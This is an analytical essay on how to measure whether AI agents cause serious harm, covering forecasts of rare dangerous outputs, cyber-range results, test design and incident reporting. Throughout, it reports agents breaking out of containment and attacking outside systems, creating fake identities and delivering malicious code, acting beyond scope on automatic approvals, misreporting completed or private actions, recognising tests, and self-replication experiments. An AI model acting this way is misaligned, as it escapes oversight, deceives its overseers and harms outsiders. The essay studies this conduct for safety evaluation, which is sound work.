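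Suppose that, in a test with 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from -6 to -4, shrinking in size by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step, one query in 10,000 will have at least about a 1 in 460 chance, and one in 100,000 will have at least about a 1 in 60 chance. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But 100,000 queries from users would probably include one that produced the behaviour about once in every 60 times it was sent.

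The same measurements also give the chance that at least one output goes wrong when each query is sent once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that this total can be high even when no single query is particularly dangerous, so an attacker who sends enough queries does not need a clever prompt.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with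 72% for a simpler method that models the whole distribution instead of only its extreme end.

A factor of ten is a generous margin, and the forecasts that fell outside it seem to have been far off. The average error across all these forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten. If 72% were off by no more than one power of ten, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of more than 3,000.

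Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned actions, which are closer to what worried NBC News. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it questions with two possible answers, one of which involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than the other. Those are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two given answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

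The method would be expensive for agents. Running each of 1,000 situations 100 times takes 100,000 runs, which would cost $8.5 million at $85 a run, the price of a long attempt on AISI's cyber range. Developers could save money by dropping situations that look safe early on, as Jones and colleagues suggest for chatbots. Agents also bring a problem of scale that more money wouldn't solve. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while companies' models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but could not check.

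They also assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did. The method corrects for having too few tests, but not for tests that differ from real use. An attacker who studies the model, or a company that finds a new use for it, changes the kinds of query it receives. The behaviour at Hugging Face depended on hundreds of agents exchanging messages, so testing one agent on single queries would have missed it.

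### What the clean record was worth in June 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic said it knew of no agentic misalignment in real deployments. This claim is narrower than Tang's because it covers only models that choose a harmful act for their own reasons. The deletion of Replit's database the following month was more like an accident, and people directed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so neither clearly contradicts Anthropic's statement. The statement was also limited to what Anthropic knew, and the company explained in the same study why such misalignment would be rare.

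Few agents were in a position to do what Claude did in the test. Anthropic noted that most people still used AI only through chat, and it called an agent that handled a company's email without human involvement a "hypothetical future use case". If almost nobody had given an agent that job, it is unsurprising that no such agent has blackmailed anyone.

Good figures on how closely companies watched their agents in mid-2025 are hard to find, but events a year later suggest that many incidents would have gone unnoticed. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI did not discover its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in until six days after it ended, and admitted its involvement two days later. OpenAI has a security team and some of the best tools in the industry. A small firm might never have noticed an incident caused by an agent in its accounts department,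 or might have blamed a careless employee for it.

A firm that did find out had little reason to tell anyone, since it would be embarrassing to admit that it had given an agent too much access. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, and its reporting duties fall on the developers of the largest models. The Replit case became known because the victim chose to talk about it.

Suppose, for illustration, that if agents could cause worse harm, there was a 40% chance that one had met the right situation and acted by June 2025, a 50% chance that somebody then noticed and realised an agent was responsible, and a 50% chance that they told the public. The chance that we would have heard about it, d, is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Someone who started out 50% confident that agents could cause such harm should still be 47% confident after seeing no reports of it. For that figure to fall below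 40%, d would have to exceed one-third, which would take chances of about 70% at each of the three steps. That seems too high for mid-2025.

Tang had not seen serious harm, but that was weak support for his view, however well placed he was to see it. The measurements of planning and reliability at the time were much better support. The harm that followed does not prove that agents could already cause it when he spoke, because the models improved. Replit's case is the exception, because it came only a month later and it is hard to believe that agents had only just become able to delete a database.

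Any evidence from the absence of worse harm is about the models in use at the time, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Developers have since replaced them with models that can complete attacks the older ones could not, so the older models' good behaviour is only partly a guide to how the new ones will behave.

### The evidence from wide use

By late 2026 the record covers far more use, so the absence of worse harm is stronger evidence for the sceptics' view. Criminals have had capable coding agents for over a year. Many people have given agents control of their computers, often with very little caution. If these tools made it easy to cause a catastrophe, somebody would probably have caused one by now, on purpose or by accident.

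This argument is stronger for the worst harms than for moderate ones, because nobody could hide the deaths of 50 people, whereas a stolen mailbox may go unnoticed for years. Suppose agents capable of a catastrophe would have a 30% chance of causing one in any year. If we start with a 50% probability that agents are capable, one year without a catastrophe lowers it to 41%, two years to 33% and five years to 14%. This calculation assumes that agents stay the same, but they change. If a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, the years before its release are weaker evidence about what it can do.

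It can still be hard to tell whether an agent caused a failure, and people can blame one wrongly or miss one that was responsible. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence might be behind them. Investigators found more ordinary causes, including a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank. Neither the officials nor the companies reported any evidence of malicious AI. If observers count every unexplained failure as an AI attack, a report of catastrophe will be nearly as hard to interpret as the absence of one.

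If a catastrophe next year would make someone more confident that agents are dangerous, a year without one has to make them less confident, if only slightly. Their present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would have after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely the outcomes are. In the example with even odds and a d of 20%, there is a 10% chance of seeing the harm, which would raise the estimate to 100%, and a 90% chance of not seeing it, which would lower it to 44.4%. The weighted average, 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 44.4, is 50. It is therefore inconsistent to treat every year without a catastrophe as irrelevant, as some people who worry about AI do, on the grounds that the harm hasn't appeared yet.

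If someone denies this, no possible record could count against the claim. Sceptics who put each new incident down to a contrived test, poor security or a publicity stunt have also stopped learning from events.

### Ladish's forecast

A forecast of worse harm can be tested if it specifies beforehand what should happen and by when. Tang gave no date, but Ladish gave one in the same article. He accepted that nobody had observed AI models replicating themselves in the wild, but he expected that within "a year or two" companies would be unable to stop models from hacking their way out and copying themselves around the internet. His window therefore runs from about June 2026 to June 2027.

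As of mid-November 2026, part of what he described has happened. In July, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, and broke into other companies' systems. But published accounts of the incident do not describe an agent copying its own weights to an outside machine. Sourbut (2026) makes the same distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. He thinks AI systems have already broken out of their developers' containment and into other people's systems, while full escape is still "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

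Laboratory results have moved closer to Ladish's view. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from his own group, showed agents copying an openly available model onto deliberately vulnerable machines, with much more success than models from 2025 had. Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that some current models could complete the whole process in simplified tests, and that small models might be only months behind. Gupta (2026) notes in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that those tests left out some security steps and that Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly. Engadget's Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, since computer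 worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades.

None of these experiments tests the forecast's central claim, that companies would try to stop the copying and fail. It is also easier for an agent to copy a model that anyone can download than to steal its own weights from a developer that guards them. The forecast has not come true yet, but it has several months left and looks more plausible than it did in June 2025.

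Ladish's prediction will be hard to score because he predicted an ability. A model might be able to escape but never try, so June 2027 could pass without an escape even if he was right. A missed deadline should therefore lower confidence in his view moderately. An uneventful year would hardly refute the even more cautious claim that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September 2026. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

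A forecast that anyone could check would name an event and a deadline. For example, it might say that by 30 June 2027 a developer or an independent investigator will confirm that a model copied its own weights out of a system meant to contain it and ran on machines nobody had given it. Ladish and Tang could each put a probability on that today, and after the deadline readers could see whose estimate was closer.

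## What a realistic test would have to show

Tang told NBC News that he expected later research to look for harm in more open-ended settings. Several teams have since tried this, but their results are hard to compare because some tested the most dangerous things an agent can do, while others tested how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Whether an agent can and whether it does

A test of whether an agent *can* do serious harm should give it every advantage, including the best scaffold, a large budget, a clear order to do the damage and no safety filters. One confirmed success is enough to show that it can. To learn whether the agent *does* serious harm in ordinary work, the tester should use the product as sold, with its filters and default permissions, and measure how often harm occurs. A single bad run means little in this second test because it doesn't establish a rate.

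AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a test of the first kind. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company with three separate networks, strong access controls and no deliberately planted route through them. The agents started without passwords and had to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. From 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on that network is above about 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

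This removes one doubt about AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, which had a built-in path and weak defences, but other doubts remain. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI turned off one of Windows' stronger defences because it worked badly inside the simulation, and a router error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results did not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

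People become too alarmed when they read a result like this as a forecast of what the product will do. A customer's copy of Astra has its filters on, and nobody has ordered it to attack anything. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* likewise warns that the results of AISI's live-internet runs in July are not a failure rate for commercial AI.

Conversely, good behaviour at ordinary work does not prove that an agent is harmless. A year of handling email well is very weak evidence of what the same model would do for a thief who had persuaded it to bypass its filters, or in a laboratory that runs it without them.

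An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. If it never sends an email, it can't leak anything in it, but its successor may well send the email. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea allowed for this in a joint test of 12 everyday tasks, published in June 2026 as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues). They marked a safety criterion as "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step where it could have broken it. In Korea's runs of its own six tasks, that happened with 19% of the criteria for the least competent model and 5% for the most competent.

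### Requirements for a test of ordinary use

Critics have raised a different objection to nearly every part of the engineered scenarios. A test that could settle the argument would have to answer all of these objections.

| Requirement | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| Tasks drawn from real use | The situation never arises outside a laboratory |
| Several ways out | The researchers left the agent only one thing to do |
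| Real tools and permissions | Describing an action is different from taking it |
| People or software that resist | Nobody tried to stop the agent |
| Enough repeated runs | The result was luck |
| Harm measured by outcome | The agent only wrote that it would do harm |
| A comparison with a person or a simple script | An employee or an old program would have done the same |
| An agent that cannot tell it is being tested | It was playing along, or on its best behaviour |

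A realistic test would sample its tasks from records of work people actually gave to agents. The sample has to keep the routine tasks, because without them testers can't calculate how often problems occur. Testers can add extra cases of a rare situation if they give those cases less weight in the final rate.

If a test gives the agent a way to avoid causing harm, such as asking for permission, that option has to work when the agent takes it. AISI ran into this problem in September 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before the model's public release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model often asked for permission before attacking software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as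 approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A manager would presumably have said no, and the test cannot show whether Astra would have obeyed.

Baek and colleagues tested agents with nearly realistic tools. The agents used the same connectors that companies use to link models to databases, calendars and code repositories, and the researchers did not clean up the data the tools returned. One code repository, for example, contained old files and history unrelated to the task. Most services were local copies, but the Korean institute connected its agents to a real Slack workspace, where people could see the agents' posts.

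Permissions are harder to get right because users' habits differ. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty researchers probe six live OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026. The agents had unrestricted command-line access and could rewrite their own instructions. This went against OpenClaw's security advice, which also warns against letting strangers message an agent. A careful company wouldn't grant such permissions, but some hobbyists certainly do, so a tester should say which users the permissions are meant to represent.

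Resistance can come from customers as well as from security staff. In one of Singapore's tasks, a customer whose laptop is late keeps demanding the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must keep secret. Over ten runs each on Singapore's system, two of the three models met every criterion for doing the job correctly but failed at least one safety criterion every time. The third model never failed a safety criterion. But a language model played the customer, and in some runs it invented approvals or began to behave like the assistant. Giving it more background mostly fixed this. Human role-players would be better where the budget allows.

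By the rule of three, the number of runs a test needs depends on how rare a failure it has to detect. It also depends on how many different situations the runs cover. It helps, too, if a second team rebuilds the test from the same plan. Singapore and Korea did this, and on Singapore's six tasks the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs on Singapore's system but only 35% on Korea's. A reader who saw only one of these results would have trusted it too much.

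Tests should measure outcomes partly because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out, harm seldom follows directly from a model's output but depends on what then happens in the world. Agents also misreport what they have done. In the Korean flight-booking task, an agent clicked "Pay", claimed to see a payment confirmation that had not appeared, and entered two flights as confirmed in a real calendar. Another agent, handling a refund, reminded itself not to reveal the customer's internal risk flags, then pasted them into its message to the customer and recorded that it had kept them private. Anyone who graded that agent on its reasoning would have passed it. A grader should check what the mail server sent, what the bank paid and which files still exist.

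Researchers tend not to compare agents with a person or a script doing the same task. Suppose an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong address once in 400 working weeks, and the temporary worker who used to do the job did so once in 200. The agent then makes this mistake half as often as the worker did. For attacks, the natural comparison is an ordinary scanning program. If that program gets into the same network, the agent has added little except cost.

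### Whether the agent can tell it is being tested

A realistic test would also have to keep the model from recognizing that it is being tested, which is becoming harder. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's written remarks about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. These remarks are only a rough measure of whether a model recognizes a test, because it may respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

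In later results, how often models showed awareness of being tested depended heavily on the test. In 12 of 20 runs of the disputed-experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. AISI called awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its September results. Baek and colleagues, however, found that explicit awareness was rare and occurred only in the flight-booking task, which had the most complicated website. A test seems fairly hard to recognize when it consists of everyday work with untidy data. Baek and colleagues do not identify their three models, though, so differences between models may explain part of the gap.

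In the flight-booking runs, agents that noticed they were being tested became careless. After an error with a payment card, one agent decided that the site was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another could not open the booking site, so it made up a reservation, reasoning that it was in a test environment anyway. Critics on both sides usually assume instead that an agent will either misbehave or behave well when it notices a test.

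An agent that mistakes a real website for part of a test is dangerous at work. Something close to this happened in the Anthropic evaluations that breached three organisations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* says the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the machines connected to the internet. A good test should therefore also measure how often an agent mistakes real work for a test.

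Testers can make a test harder to recognize by replaying real conversations. OpenAI has built tests from conversations people had with its products, with the new model writing the next reply. Everything before that reply is genuine, so there are few signs of a test. The method suits chat better than long agent tasks, because once an agent takes an action the original model did not take, the record doesn't show the result. The tester then has to generate one using a copy of the system or a simulation.

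Testers can also measure how well a model can tell a test from real use. They could show a separate copy of the model the openings of 100 test runs and 100 real sessions, and ask which are which. A model that was only guessing would get about half right and would seldom score above 57%. Testers have to use a separate copy because asking a model during a test changes its behaviour, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

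### How the existing designs compare

Of the designs compared here, OpenAI's replays do best at using real tasks and hiding the test from the model, but a reply in a conversation is weak evidence that an agent could cause real losses. The table compares the other designs.

| Design | Method | Main result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues, 2026 | 12 office tasks, three models, ten runs of each task per model on each of two systems | Fully correct and safe in 15 to 58% of runs, depending on model, tasks and system | Human customers, many more situations, a human baseline |
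| Shapira and colleagues, 2026 | Twenty researchers try to break six live agents over two weeks | At least ten significant security breaches | Repeated runs, ordinary users, recommended security settings |
| AISI's simulation, September 2026 | Security task in a simulated internet, with filters against hacking off | Complete attacks out of scope in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, none for GPT-5.5 | Safeguards as sold, a supervisor who can refuse, concealment |
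| AISI's Zero Energy, December 2026 | Agent ordered to take over a hardened network, with safeguards off | 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 for the two Astra models | Defenders who respond, ordinary tasks |

The 29.2% in the Astra simulation measures inclination as well as ability, because nobody told the model to attack the outside targets. Inside the simulation, Astra created fake identities, used them to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

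The gap between Astra and Sol is good evidence of a difference between the models, since both faced the same conditions. The 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence about the product, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. Running the test again with those safeguards on would show how much they help. If they stopped 99 attacks in 100, the figure would fall to about 0.3%. AISI says only that the model could "possibly" attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

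Shapira and colleagues tested what agents can do, rather than how often they do it. They argue, correctly, that one concrete failure is enough to prove a weakness exists. In their first case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. After checking twice that she approved, but without asking its owner, it reset the account and lost access to its mail.

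Their setup also produced some evidence for Tang's view. The agents had two ways to start work without a prompt, a check-in every 30 minutes and scheduled jobs, but they hardly used them. Even when told to act on their own, they kept asking for detailed instructions. In February 2026, at least with this scaffold, agents still relied on people to start and direct much of their work.

### Realism and the safety of outsiders

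The most realistic way to learn what an agent will do to strangers is to let it interact with real ones. In July, a software maintainer faced fake identities in a test of this kind, which he had not agreed to take part in. Cutting the agent off from the outside world protects people like him, but it leaves more signs that the test environment is fake.

Isolation can also fail, as it did in July when OpenAI thought its agents were cut off. Testers should plan for the agent to find a gap by keeping real passwords out of the test and watching the network while the test runs. Eurasia Review reports that by October AISI had described extra layers of isolation, live monitoring and safer test designs, and had accepted that no single layer would be enough. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

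For many tasks, testers can compromise without losing much realism. The people who receive an agent's messages can be volunteers, as they were in *Agents of Chaos*. A gateway can catch every outgoing email and pass it to a role-player who answers in the recipient's name. This works well for email because a real reply may take an hour anyway. Payments can go to a ledger that looks like the bank's. Copies of real mailboxes contain messages from people who never agreed to their use, so the tester has to change names and details without making the mail look artificial.

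Attacks on outsiders are the hardest to test realistically. A convincing copy of the internet is expensive to build, and the September simulation shows that even a government institute cannot be sure a model will treat it as real. Tests of such attacks will probably stay less realistic than they should be, and accidents will remain important evidence.

### Reports of incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling such accidents. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

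National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definition of an "SI control incident", which occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so if an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

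This definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face and probably Replit's deletion during a code freeze. It would exclude GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters thefts because people directed them. The deletion at DataTalks.Club is doubtful, since the agent seems to have made a mistake within its permissions. A count of control incidents would therefore miss most of the worst harm so far, but it would be a good measure of how often agents exceed their limits by themselves, the part of the dispute where evidence from ordinary use is weakest.

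Several of the practices would also improve the evidence. Operators should keep logs that agents cannot alter, and have people and models from a different family check what happened. The investigators of the July break-in had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attacking models. Before restarting an agent, operators should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, which is itself a fairly realistic test. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes a further rule that concerns the safety of outsiders: operators should use AI systems to attack their own controls only where out-of-scope actions "could not result in harm to critical systems".

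The practices are aimed mainly at organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. In a TechRadar article, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out the victims. Between July and October 2026, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions in training or testing. He counts more than 80 in all, and says about half reached an outside party. The companies were often slow to discover incidents and to notify others. An Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not notice for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. Mitiga sells security services, so its executive has a reason to stress the gaps, but the figures for these delays come from the companies' own accounts.

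Unlike tests, incident reports come from real systems and can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. AISI found earlier incidents useful for assessing Astra, but said that spotting new kinds of failure remains an open problem. A count of incidents also doesn't give a failure rate, so companies would need to publish how many runs they made as well. Thirty incidents would be alarming among 10,000 long agent runs but rather reassuring among 100 million.

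They would also need to describe incidents in the same way. Eurasia Review proposes a short record of the original task and tools, what the agent did beyond them, the evidence, how someone caught it, who was affected, and the conditions for restarting. The record would separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans broader guidance that may also cover misuse and malfunction. Monitoring of AI in everyday use is less advanced. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote for NIST in March that the best practices, tested methods and even vocabulary for such monitoring were still nascent.

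### A specification for a company email agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to handle email for its 200 employees. The agent would read, answer, file and delete messages, book meetings and send documents from a shared drive. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate what a decisive test might involve.

The first part tests whether the agent can do serious harm. Testers build copies of 60 different company systems, each with backups and a security analyst on duty. They give the agent its strongest scaffold, turn off its filters and order it to steal the client files and destroy the originals, with access only to the email account at the start. The agent succeeds if it causes a level 4 loss, meaning that the files have reached an outside server or no backup survives. An engineer checks that the agent did not exploit a fault in the simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost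 $168. At that price, 60 runs would cost about $10,000, and the analysts' time, over 900 hours, would cost more than that.

The second part tests whether the product does harm in ordinary use. The testers collect records of one past working week from each of 1,000 consenting employees at 100 or more companies. They change the names but leave the rest of the content alone, and they keep the uneventful weeks. The agent runs with the filters and permissions of the version on sale. It can leave a task undone, report a problem or ask a manager, who is a real person and sometimes answers late or says no. The agent works through each week once, then repeats 100 of them nine more times to show whether its failures recur, for a total of 1,900 runs.

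Two graders read the server logs and assign a harm level without knowing who did the work. They also grade the employee's recorded actions from that week and the output of a simple script that sorts and forwards mail by fixed rules. Uninstructed actions go into a separate count, so that a break-in that causes no harm still appears in the results.

A third part deals with the contrived scenarios by estimating how often they would lead to harm in real use, which the blackmail study could not do. Testers scatter that study's pressures, such as an impending replacement and an executive's secret, through 200 of the weeks, leaving harmless options open. Separately, they search 10,000 real weeks to see how often such a combination occurs. If it turned up in 20 of them and the agent did harm in 10 of its 200 runs, the overall rate would be 0.2% × 5%, or one in 10,000 weeks. A company with 200 mailboxes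 accumulates about 10,000 mailbox-weeks a year, so it should expect about one such incident a year.

| Part | Result that would support Tang | Result that would refute him |
|---|---|---|
| Can it? 60 companies, filters off | No level 4 loss | A level 4 loss that the agent repeats on a rebuilt copy |
| Does it? 1,000 ordinary weeks, product as sold | No level 4 loss, and level 3 losses no more common than among employees | Level 4 losses in five or more weeks, and more often than among employees |
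| Do the contrived results carry over? 200 altered weeks | No harm once harmless options exist, or no such situation in 10,000 real weeks | Harm in several runs, and situations common enough to produce an incident a year |

Anything in between would call for more runs. The thresholds follow from statistical limits, which assume that the cases are independent. No loss in 60 companies would mean a success rate below about 5%, which could still be enough for a criminal with a thousand targets. No loss in 1,000 weeks would mean a rate below 0.3%, but this company could still suffer up to 30 large losses a year, so it should keep its backups. Five losses in 1,000 weeks would mean a true rate of at least about 0.2%, or 20 large losses a year.

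A clean result is less trustworthy if the agent could tell it was being tested. If a separate copy of the model can pick out the test weeks more than 57% of the time, good behaviour in the second and third parts should not count in Tang's favour. Harmful runs in which the agent wrote that nothing was real should be counted separately. They are weaker evidence of what the agent is inclined to do, but they matter to a company whose real mail the agent might mistake for fake.

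The testers should publish the thresholds before the first run. That would answer Sacks's complaint that researchers rework a prompt until they get a headline, and stop sceptics from finding a new objection after seeing the result.

The parts of the test could easily give conflicting results. An agent might empty the client files on command in the first part and then handle 1,000 ordinary weeks without a serious loss. Tang would still be right about how agents behave at work, despite being wrong about what they can do. The company could reasonably buy the agent but would have to be very careful about who can give it orders.
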